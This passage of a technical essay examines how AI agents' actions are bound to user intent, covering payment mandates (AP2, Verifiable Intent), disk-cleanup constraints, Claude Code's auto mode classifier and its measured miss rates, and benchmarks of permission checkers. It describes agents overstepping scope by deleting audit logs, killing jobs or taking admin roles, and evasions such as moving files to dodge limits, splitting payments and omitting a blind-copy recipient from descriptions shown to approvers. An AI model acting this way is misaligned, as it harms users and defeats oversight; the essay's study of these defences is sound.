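The first equation means that every requirement is filled. The second means that every product in the basket fills some requirement, so the test fails if the merchant adds a warranty as a separate item. AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, which standard algorithms can solve. Matching products in order can give the wrong answer. Suppose one requirement accepts red or blue shoes, another accepts only red, and the basket has one pair of each. Code that assigns the red pair to the first requirement leaves only the blue pair for the second, and so rejects a valid basket.

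The test specifies products by identifier, which suits shoes better than some other purchases. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The price cap is easy to write, but none of the ten types can express "close to the main stage", so somebody would have to turn it into a list of acceptable tickets, possibly before the tickets go on sale. AP2 does let a merchant bring the buyer back to confirm when the request isn't for a specific product.

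AP2's *Core Concepts* describes an earlier design with an "intent mandate", which included an ordinary-language statement of how the agent understood the request. Version 0.2 uses typed constraints that code can test. The intent mandate could have preserved the phrase "close to the main stage", which might have helped a person settle a dispute afterwards, even though ordinary code couldn't have enforced it.

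### Shoes for Saturday

AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase of gold sneakers for $199, under a $200 cap, with standard shipping and 30-day returns. Suppose the buyer wants to wear them to a wedding on Saturday. On Monday, they sign open mandates that specify the product, the shop, the cap and payment by Thursday. The agent finds the sneakers on Wednesday. Standard shipping is free and takes a week, while express shipping costs $15 and takes two days.

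| Condition | Standard shipping | Express shipping |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of the chosen shoes | Pass | Pass |
| The chosen shop | Pass | Pass |
| No more than $200 | Pass: $199 | Fail: $214 |
| Payment by Thursday | Pass | Pass |
| Arrival by Saturday (not in the mandates) | No: next Wednesday | Yes: Friday |

Standard shipping meets every constraint, and the signatures and digests are all valid, but the shoes arrive four days after the wedding. The buyer can return them but won't have them for the wedding on Saturday. Express shipping would have gone $14 over the cap, so the constraints ruled it out, although the buyer would gladly have paid the extra.

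Let *W* be the set of outcomes that the buyer would accept if they knew all the relevant facts, and *C* the set that satisfies the constraints. The standard order is in *C* but not in *W*, and the express order is in *W* but not in *C*. Adding a constraint can only remove outcomes from *C*. A delivery deadline would exclude the late order, but then neither order would pass and the buyer would get no shoes. To get the shoes in time, the buyer would also have to raise the cap.

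AP2's execution date doesn't help, because it limits when the payment happens, not when the shoes arrive. Developers can define a new constraint by specifying its name, fields and test procedure, but a merchant whose software doesn't recognise the constraint must treat it as failed. The merchant can then ask the buyer to approve the final checkout directly, so a new constraint may bring back the prompts that autonomous mode was meant to avoid.

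The result also depends on how the system treats details that no constraint mentions. AP2 lets the agent choose them, which is how the agent came to choose the shipping. The "allow similar" rules that Kodathala and colleagues built into ASU instead fix every detail they don't explicitly free. If the buyer had approved an example order with express shipping under such a rule, the agent could not have switched to standard. But such a rule needs an example order, and a buyer waiting for tickets to go on sale doesn't have one.

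### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a similar framework in draft at version 0.1, defines a chain of signed credentials that provides evidence that an agent stayed within the authority a person gave it.

Its constraints are similarly limited. They describe the transaction, such as what the agent buys and for how much, but not the circumstances in which it happens, as Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) point out in a proposed extension also titled *Verifiable Intent*. For instance, no constraint requires a trading venue to be open or the buyer's account to hold enough money. In the notation *L(s, a)*, the existing constraints test the action *a*, and the proposed ones would also test the state *s*.

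Both frameworks are now with the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026. Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, says that Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google and that it is compatible with AP2. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair a working group that is writing specifications for agent payments.

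Neither framework is a finished FIDO standard. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes them as initial contributions that the group will evaluate and develop further, so the constraint types could still change. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Shikiar listed clear, auditable limits on agents' transactions as work still to be done. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, is also working on its own framework. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that it would let the parties to a card payment find out what the consumer had authorised an agent to do.

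### Constraints for the disk

The owner of the build server could write similar constraints for the cleanup. The goal is disk usage below 800 GB when the build starts at 22:00, and the limits are:

```
every deleted file is inside /srv/cache
the task deletes no more than 250 GB in total
no deletion happens after 22:00
```

Suppose variation C happens at 21:00, when the agent turns to the 200 GB of logs. Whether the limits protect the logs depends on where they are:

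| Test | Logs in `/srv/logs` | Logs in `/srv/cache/build-logs` |
|---|---|---|
| Inside `/srv/cache` | Fail | Pass |
| No more than 250 GB | Pass: 200 GB | Pass: 200 GB |
| Before 22:00 | Pass | Pass |
| Result | The logs survive, but the disk stays at 950 GB and the build can't run | The disk drops to 750 GB and the build runs, but the audit logs are gone |

Only the directory limit can protect the audit logs. The cap and the deadline would stop a much larger or later deletion, but deleting the logs exceeds neither. If the logs are inside the cache, the agent deletes them while meeting the goal and every limit, even though the owner would have forbidden it had they known about the audit.

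The directory limit can also fail when the logs are outside the cache. An agent that isn't allowed to delete `/srv/logs` might move it to `/srv/cache/old-logs` and then delete it there. Each step obeys the limit as written. The agent needn't be hostile to do this, since moving files before deleting them is an ordinary way to tidy a disk. The owner could forbid moves as well, but the agent could still empty the log files without deleting them. A better limit would forbid any change to files outside `/srv/cache`.

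That limit also blocks harmless actions. If the server has 180 GB of old installation packages in `/var/tmp`, deleting them would solve the problem, and the owner would probably be happy with that. The owner actually wants the agent to delete only things that nobody needs or that the build can recreate. Ordinary code could test that condition if every directory were labeled to show whether its contents meet it, but somebody would have to add the labels and keep them correct.

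### Who writes the constraints

Mastercard says the decisive challenge for purchases by agents is translating what people want into enforceable constraints. AP2 leaves most of this translation to the agent. The agent works out what the user wants, by a method the protocol doesn't specify, and writes the contents of the mandates. The trusted surface then shows those contents to the user.

A confused or compromised agent can propose its own limits. It might write a cap of $2,000 where the user said $200, or add a fraudulent shop to the list of merchants. AP2 relies on the constraints the user signed to limit the damage from an agent's bad choices, so looser constraints allow more damage. The trusted surface ensures that the user sees the real figure, but it has no record of what they asked for, so it will sign the mandate if they don't notice the extra zero.

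*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a way to separate these roles. In its design, called Conseca, a language model writes a new security policy for each task. The model is given only the user's request and trusted context, not the emails and files where an attacker could plant instructions. The policy states which tools the agent may use and what their arguments may contain, with reasons a person can read. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against the policy. Each task needs its own policy because whether an action is appropriate depends on the task. For example, deleting emails is appropriate when the user wants to clear out junk, but usually not when they want to answer urgent messages.

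With this separation, a planted instruction that reaches the agent can't loosen the policy. But the model that writes the policy can still get it wrong, even though it's isolated from attackers. If the task is to make room for a build, the model might allow deletions in `/srv/logs` because administrators often delete old logs. The enforcement code would then apply that policy correctly, and the agent could delete the audit logs.

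A person who knows the system can write better constraints, and an organisation can reuse them. A company might decide once that no agent may delete anything under audit, and apply that rule to every task. The rule would have saved the logs in variation C if someone had kept the list of audited directories up to date. But for a one-off purchase, the buyer usually has only the agent's draft and a few seconds to read it.

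### Limits on a running total

Most constraints apply to a single action, and code can test them with only the action and the signed approval. A limit on a total also requires a record of what the agent has already done. If *xₙ* is the *n*th payment, an amount range with maximum *m* and a budget *B* require:

*xₙ ≤ m* and *x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B*

Without the second condition, an agent with a reusable mandate and a limit of $200 per payment could spend $2,000 in ten payments. Kodathala and colleagues include such splitting among their attacks on approvals. Similarly, a disk limit of 250 GB per command would let the agent delete 200 GB of cache files and then 200 GB of something else, so the monitor has to add up deletions across commands. If it keeps the total only in memory, a restart resets the total to zero.

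A signature can't solve this, because a signed mandate doesn't change when the agent makes a payment. Somebody has to store the total, and every program that approves payments has to use the same one. Suppose a budget of $1,000 has $100 left, and two requests for $80 reach two servers at the same moment. If each server reads the old total before the other has updated it, both approve, and the agent spends $1,060.

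In *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves money before an action and reconciles the account afterwards. In the example, the first server would reserve $80, leaving $20, and the second request would fail. If a connection drops and nobody knows whether a payment went through, releasing the reserved money too early could let the agent overspend, while never releasing it could leave part of the budget unusable.

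AP2 requires whoever evaluates a budget to track the total spent, but products don't necessarily do so yet. FARIGATE checks AP2 mandates, but according to its documentation, it only records budget and recurrence constraints as evidence, and enforcement is planned for later. A user could therefore sign a $1,000 budget that is recorded correctly everywhere, yet no program at that checkpoint would add up the payments.

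What the total covers also matters. According to its documentation, Dakota, another system of spending mandates, gives each payee a separate budget unless the mandate sets an overall ceiling. With $200 for each of three payees, the agent can spend $600. Adding a fourth raises this to $800, even though nobody has changed an amount. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before anybody can add a payee. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

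AP2's line-item test doesn't let an agent buy the shoes at one shop's checkout and the socks at another's under the same open mandate. Supporting this would also require a stored record of which items the agent had already bought, or the agent might buy the shoes twice.

### Checking the outcome afterwards

Network engineers also write down goals and leave the steps to software. Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022) describe this approach in *Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315). For example, an operator might ask the network to use its capacity as fully as possible, unless the quality of service falls 20% below its historical average. The system translates this into settings for the individual devices.

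The system then keeps measuring whether the network still delivers that outcome. RFC 9315 uses the term intent drift for a network that meets its goal at first but gradually stops doing so. The system can correct the drift itself or report it to the operator, who may find that the goal needs rewording. AP2 has no equivalent step. It ends with receipts for the checkout and the payment, and doesn't check whether the shoes arrived by Saturday.

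This kind of monitoring would suit a standing goal such as keeping the build server's disk under 80% full. A program could measure disk usage every hour and start another cleanup when it gets too high. But the program would detect drift only in what it measures, so after variation C nobody would learn that the logs are missing until the auditor asks for them. A network operator who discovers such an omission can usually restore the old settings, but the build server's owner can restore the logs only if there is a backup.

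## Approving a goal and letting a model judge each action

Constraints protect only what someone thought to include. The alternative is to leave the goal in the user's own words and have a language model check each action against them. For example, the owner of the build server says "get the disk under 80% before tonight's build", the agent proposes a command, and a second model decides whether the request authorises it. Nobody has to list directories or caps in advance, and the model might reject a command that deletes the audit logs even though the owner never mentioned them.

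This is still intent binding, but a model's judgement takes the place of the limits *L(s, a)* that code could test. Let *u* be what the user has said, *h* the agent's earlier calls and *M* the judging model. The runtime executes a call only if:

*M(u, h, a₁)* = allow

This condition does not include the state of the disk, *s₁*. Like the policy-writing model in Conseca, the judging model usually can't read the files and web pages the agent works with. This makes the judge harder to manipulate but hides facts it sometimes needs.

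### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 as a middle course between approving every action by hand and running with no checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. So do actions that match the user's own allow rules, although auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
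2. File edits inside the project directory also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which here means a language model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no answer under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, it rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage adds little overhead.

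The classifier's instructions require it to check whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action relates to the user's goal. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion. According to Anthropic's documentation, even "you can force-push" doesn't clear a block on overwriting a branch's history, because the user also has to name the branch.

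At launch, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The runtime removed the agent's prose so that the agent couldn't use it to influence the classifier's decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It removed tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. Anthropic also tested other combinations. With the prose and outputs included, the classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user wanted. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

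Anthropic accepts a limitation of this design. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the identifier in a query or invented it. Anthropic has since restored to the classifier's input a few facts that ordinary code can collect. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work runs, the input now shows whether the repository contains any.

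Auto mode also comes with a long list of actions to block by default. One entry, deleting files in a shared cache directory by wildcard instead of by a specific path, matches the cleanup command almost exactly. Another covers irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, which should include the audit logs. A user can clear most of these blocks by describing the exact action, but not the "hard" ones, such as the rule against sending secrets outside. So auto mode would probably stop both `rm -r /srv/cache/2025-*` and the deletion in variation C unless the owner had specifically asked for them. This isn't certain, because the rules are written in prose and a model applies them.

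### Error rates at launch and since

Anthropic published results on three test sets when it described the system:

| Test set | Cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Blocks a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Allows a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allows a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

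The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, leaving them on about one in 250 ordinary calls, but it also approves some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% miss rate matters most for intent binding, but it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. If misses were independent and the true rate were 17%, an agent that attempted five such actions would get at least one past the classifier about 60% of the time.

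In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite a branch, but it treated a vague request, or the user's earlier approval of a similar action, as consent. One user, for example, had said "clean up the PR" without mentioning a force-push. This is the mistake O'Neill warns against in writing about consent, since agreeing to tidy something up doesn't mean agreeing to every way of tidying it. Anthropic tried to correct it by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

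Anthropic published newer figures in August 2026, when auto mode became the default on several plans. The classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, or 89%, far more than human testers did (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Willison (2026), in a piece of the same title, noted that 11% still got through and asked for more independent confirmation. The commands were also meant to be obviously dangerous, so the result is only weak evidence about how the classifier handles vague consent.

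The August results also include deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

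Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the resistance comes from the models themselves. A judge's effect is easier to see with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

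Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. But the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer who normally uses auto mode describes switching to manual approval of each call for work on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is no worse at preventing them.

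### Requests that leave the scope open

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AmPermBench to measure how often this happens. It contains 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Some requests name a single object, while others refer only to "the stale jobs" for a range of ticket numbers. An answer key lists what the agent may change in each case.

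Claude Code attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them went beyond the key. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%. Some never reached the classifier, because the agent often edited the file that recorded the objects when it couldn't find the usual command, and edits inside the project skip review. Among the actions the classifier did judge, it allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing this with Anthropic's 17%, because their benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden objects side by side.

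A later test suggests that much of the problem comes from requests that leave out the rules. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the benchmark on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, an agent from Alibaba. Their checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output. In one task, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files for certain tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit.

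The user has still lost the wrong files, as with the logs in variation C, even though it seems unfair to blame a checker for not enforcing a rule that nobody gave it.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its scope, for example that the agent may delete only files in a certain environment, owned by a certain user and belonging to a certain component. They resubmitted the recorded actions to the checkers without executing them:

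| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model as the judge helped much less. A larger OpenAI model approved 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the usual model. With a stronger model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block.

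Adding tool outputs to the original requests didn't help either. Across ten model settings, the miss rate went from 58% to 62%. With requests that included their scope, adding the same outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. For example, a tool output showing that a file belongs to a colleague helps the judge only if the request also makes clear that colleagues' files are off limits.

Some errors remained even when the scope was stated. Codex rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it gave 30 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating and a medium risk rating, then approved 16 of them, usually because the effect looked small or reversible. The model had read the request correctly in these cases, but the rule for combining its two ratings allowed the actions.

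The added sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. When the agents restarted the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Similarly, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that removing a statement of what the user had authorised raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1% on paired tasks. A clear sentence may therefore prevent more harm by guiding the agent than by guiding its judge. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so every one was complete and correct. An owner who doesn't know about the audit, for example, couldn't write the sentence that protects the logs.

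### Intent contracts

Auto mode hides the agent's reasons from the judge. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge does better when it sees those reasons, and whether it helps to stop the agent from writing commands. The experiment used cooperative models, so it measures well-intentioned overreach, not resistance to attack. A strong model, gpt-6.1-terra, planned the work. A smaller one, GLM-5.3-Flash, acted as the trusted model, which the design assumes tries to follow the user but may make mistakes.

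They compared three interfaces:

- **Blind review.** The planner writes a shell command, and the trusted model approves or refuses it after reading the user's words and the command. This copies what auto mode's classifier can see, but not the product itself.
- **Review with stated intent.** The trusted model also sees the planner's goal and a quotation from the user that supposedly authorises it. Code checks that the user really wrote those words.
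- **Contract.** The planner has no tools. It submits a short contract with a goal, a checked quotation and limits on where the step may write or connect. The trusted model then writes one tool call that carries out whatever part of the goal the user's words support.

Each interface ran on 96 prompts from AmPermBench. Many runs stopped to ask what the benchmark's unfamiliar names for environments meant, so the researchers repeated the test with a sentence explaining them. A run can count as both unauthorised and unfinished:

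| Runs out of 96 | Blind review | Review with stated intent | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts: unauthorised action | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Original prompts: work left unfinished | 76 | 87 | 76 |
| Original prompts: completed safely | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Original prompts: changed anything | 20 | 9 | 22 |
| Clarified prompts: unauthorised action | 25 | 18 | 29 |
| Clarified prompts: work left unfinished | 39 | 59 | 32 |
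| Clarified prompts: completed safely | 32 | 19 | 35 |
| Clarified prompts: changed anything | 58 | 37 | 64 |

On the original prompts, showing the judge the stated intent seems to cut unauthorised actions from ten to two. Much of that drop came from acting less often, since this interface changed something in only nine runs. On the clarified prompts, the three interfaces acted more often and were wrong in 43%, 49% and 45% of the runs in which they changed something. The planner without a judge was wrong in 40% of such runs. It took an unauthorised action in 14 runs, fewer than any arrangement with a judge.

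All the unauthorised actions on the clarified prompts hit a wrong target, and all came from requests about a range of tickets. Suppose the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale jobs" in a range. The planner looks at the cluster and picks five jobs, one of which belongs to somebody else. The judge gets a genuine quotation and five precise names, but it can't see the cluster, so it can't tell that one of the jobs isn't the user's.

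Wang and colleagues told the trusted model in the contract interface to decline unless it was clear that the user had asked to change those objects. It declined ten contracts instead of five, but the number of runs with unauthorised actions rose from 29 to 30. The instruction had little effect because the model had no grounds for uncertainty about what the user had asked for.

The same thing could happen on the disk in variation A. If the agent lists the matching directories just before it acts, its contract might name all thirteen and quote the owner's request to clear last year's cache. The name `2025-fixtures` fits that request, and nothing in the contract shows that the directory holds the only copy of the test data.

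Contracts did leave a better record. Every object the contract interface changed, including the wrong ones, appeared by name in the goal that led to the change. An auditor could find the mistake by reading the contracts, but only after the job was gone.

Contracts had their clearest advantage when a planner mixed permitted work with extra work. In ten small file-editing tasks, the researchers added a harmless request to the planner's copy of the user's message to simulate a planner widening the task. The trusted model saw the original message. Over 30 runs, contracts completed the user's task 27 times and review with stated intent 16 times, and neither carried out the added request. A reviewer can only accept or refuse a whole command, so it has to wait for the planner to submit a narrower one, and in 13 runs the planner never did. In the three contract runs that failed, the planner kept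 quoting the added sentence, and the code rejected each contract because that sentence wasn't in the user's message.

If an agent proposed to delete the cache directories and the audit logs in one command, a reviewer who objected to deleting the logs would have to block the cache deletion too. With a contract, the trusted model could write a command that deletes only the cache. Runs took longer with contracts, with a median of 179 seconds on the original prompts, compared with 82 seconds for blind review.

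### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google applies a similar check to web browsing. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini. After the agent plans an action, the Critic checks whether it serves the user's stated goal and vetoes it if not. The Critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Google Cloud lists the Critic among the protections for auto browse, Chrome's browsing agent.

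Checking whether an action serves the goal is a looser test than the one Anthropic's classifier applies. Deleting the audit logs serves the goal of freeing space, so a check based only on this test could approve variation C. The looser test suits Chrome, where the main concern is a web page that redirects the agent towards another goal, such as sending the user's data to a stranger.

The Critic's limited view may also let unwanted effects through. In the warranty example from *Before Acting, Change the State*, pressing the checkout button matches the user's request, but the added warranty is on the page, which the Critic doesn't read.

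Chrome uses other safeguards alongside the Critic. Code checks sites against a list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and the agent needs the user's confirmation before it visits one. The agent also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. Another component limits which sites the agent can use for a task. Parker gives no error rates for the Critic, so nobody outside Google can compare its accuracy with auto mode's.

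### Arguments for and against judged intent

The best argument for having a model judge each action is that it can apply conditions nobody wrote down for the task. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another session, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs. In a third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Few engineers would have thought to write constraints against all three beforehand.

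A judge can also apply criteria that are hard to express in code, such as "close to the main stage" in the concert example. It also rarely disrupts the user's work, which matters because people turn off checks that do.

In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the downside of this convenience. They took 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office work, and offered each defence calls that the task didn't need. They weighted each call by the harm it could do, so an unnecessary balance check counted for much less than a payment to a stranger.

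| Defence, with Claude Sonnet 5 deciding | How it decides | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Legitimate calls refused | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | A model judges each call | 30% | 1.3–2.5% | −3.4 points |
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 8% | 5.4% | −11.3 points |
| Progent | A model writes rules and updates them; code enforces them | 10% | 13.3% | 0 points |
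| AC4A | A model writes rules once; code enforces them | 11% | 29.4% | −35.1 points |

Auto mode left about three times as much open as the others, though Sharma and colleagues could score it only on calls that its agent actually issued. Permission Assistant also judges each call and was the tightest of the four, so using a judge doesn't necessarily make a system loose. Written rules don't have to stop work either, since Progent's agent finished as many tasks as it did without a defence. Auto mode was designed for coding and tuned to avoid interruptions, and both choices probably hurt its score on this test.

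The main objection is that a model can misread the user's words. A program that compares two digests gives the same answer every time, and anyone can repeat the comparison. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. An approval record that contains only "a model allowed this" therefore shows less than a record that the action satisfied a constraint, because a second judgement might differ.

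A model judge's error rate depends on the actions it is judging. Auto mode's miss rate was 17% on Anthropic's set of overeager actions, 11% on obviously dangerous commands and 81% on AmPermBench, where the classifier never saw some of the actions. A user can't know in advance which of these their own request resembles. An attacker can look for cases that the judge gets wrong. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but it runs a second package that steals data, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could catch it.

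A model that judges each action can even overlook a limit the user stated. If the user tells Claude Code not to touch the logs, the classifier treats this as a reason to block. But according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier finds such instructions by rereading the conversation each time. When a long conversation fills the model's memory, Claude Code condenses it, and the instruction about the logs may be lost. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee, because Claude Code applies those rules before the classifier checks the action.

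*SudoBench* (2026) tested how much of this work could be done by code. Its agents had to decide for themselves which requests were properly authorised. They carried out most of the unauthorised requests when they weren't told who had authorised what, and even with full information they failed on 37% to 39% of the authorised ones. A check that ran outside the model and had the right answers blocked every unauthorised call, but it couldn't make the agents complete the authorised requests.

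Judges and written limits fail in different cases, so it makes sense to use both. The owner of the build server could write a deny rule for `/srv/logs` if they know the logs matter, name the directories the agent may delete, and use the classifier for actions they didn't foresee. Anthropic sets up Claude Code to apply a company's fixed prohibitions first and then the classifier. It still advises users to manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

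## What approvers notice in a command, a change or a goal

Manual review helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. If they don't, the runtime enforces the mistaken approval exactly as recorded. In experiments from 2026, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Both human and automated approvers did better with more information about what an action would do, provided that the information didn't come from the agent.

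### How often people refuse a dangerous command

Anthropic reported in its engineering post on auto mode that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and gave a figure of 97% in its August 2026 announcement. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so these rates don't prove that nobody reads the prompts.

A better test is to insert a request that should be refused. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Nothing dangerous would run even if the tester approved it, and the vendor recorded whether they did.

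Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Neither stopped another 110. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

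The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so they may have read less carefully, but they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were supposed to be obvious. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. Still, the gap is so large that these factors probably affected its size more than its direction.

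Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. According to Anthropic, 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?*, which surveyed 115 practitioners after interviewing 18, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a product shouldn't treat them as a settled preference. Users who approve fewer commands may still monitor the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often.

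Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with.

### One command with two effects

Even a careful reader can't always tell from a command what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which is supposed to delete old build files and rebuild the program. What `clean` deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it deletes only the build directory, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. The command is identical in both, just as the cleanup command in variation A is the same before and after the thirteenth directory appears.

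Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks for a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and the same command, but with a harmless tool. The researchers then varied what a language model received before it approved or blocked each command:

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
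|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The command and the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects instead | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and observed effects, without the conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

Without seeing a command's effects, the model could prevent more harm only by blocking more commands, safe and harmful alike. Predicted effects helped it stop dangerous commands but left it too uncertain to approve the safe ones. The researchers' system, Caper, observes the effects by running the command in a container with no network access and recording what changes. It keeps the result if the model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. In one task, a deployment tool also replaced a source file with a comment, and the model blocked the command because the report included the file's old and new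 contents.

Replacing the built-in classifier in Claude Code's auto mode with Caper cut harmful outcomes on these tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper still relies on the approver's judgement, because it has no approved change set to compare the effects with. When a weaker model did the approving, showing it the observed effects cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model apparently approved more readily without getting better at recognising damage.

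### Who describes the action

Sometimes the call contains everything an approver needs, but the approver reads the agent's description of it instead. Kodathala and colleagues tested how much this matters, with 15 language models from nine vendors as approvers. The models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. They saw each request either in the agent's words or on a page that the ASU gateway generated from the call. In one attack, the user asks the agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outsider. The agent's description leaves out the blind copy but is otherwise true.

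All 15 models approved the email when judging from the description, one of them because "The action matches the user's request exactly". They all refused it when they saw the call, which listed both recipients. Across all the attacks, the models refused 30% when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the trusted page. Every model improved, and the worst went from 13% to 90%.

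The difference depended on what the description left out. When the models had only the agent's description, they never caught a decoy recipient, because the description contained no sign of one. But they caught 96% of the attacks that used a lookalike web address, because the agent repeated the address in its description. The trusted page was least effective, at 88%, when the attacker substituted a plausible-looking value.

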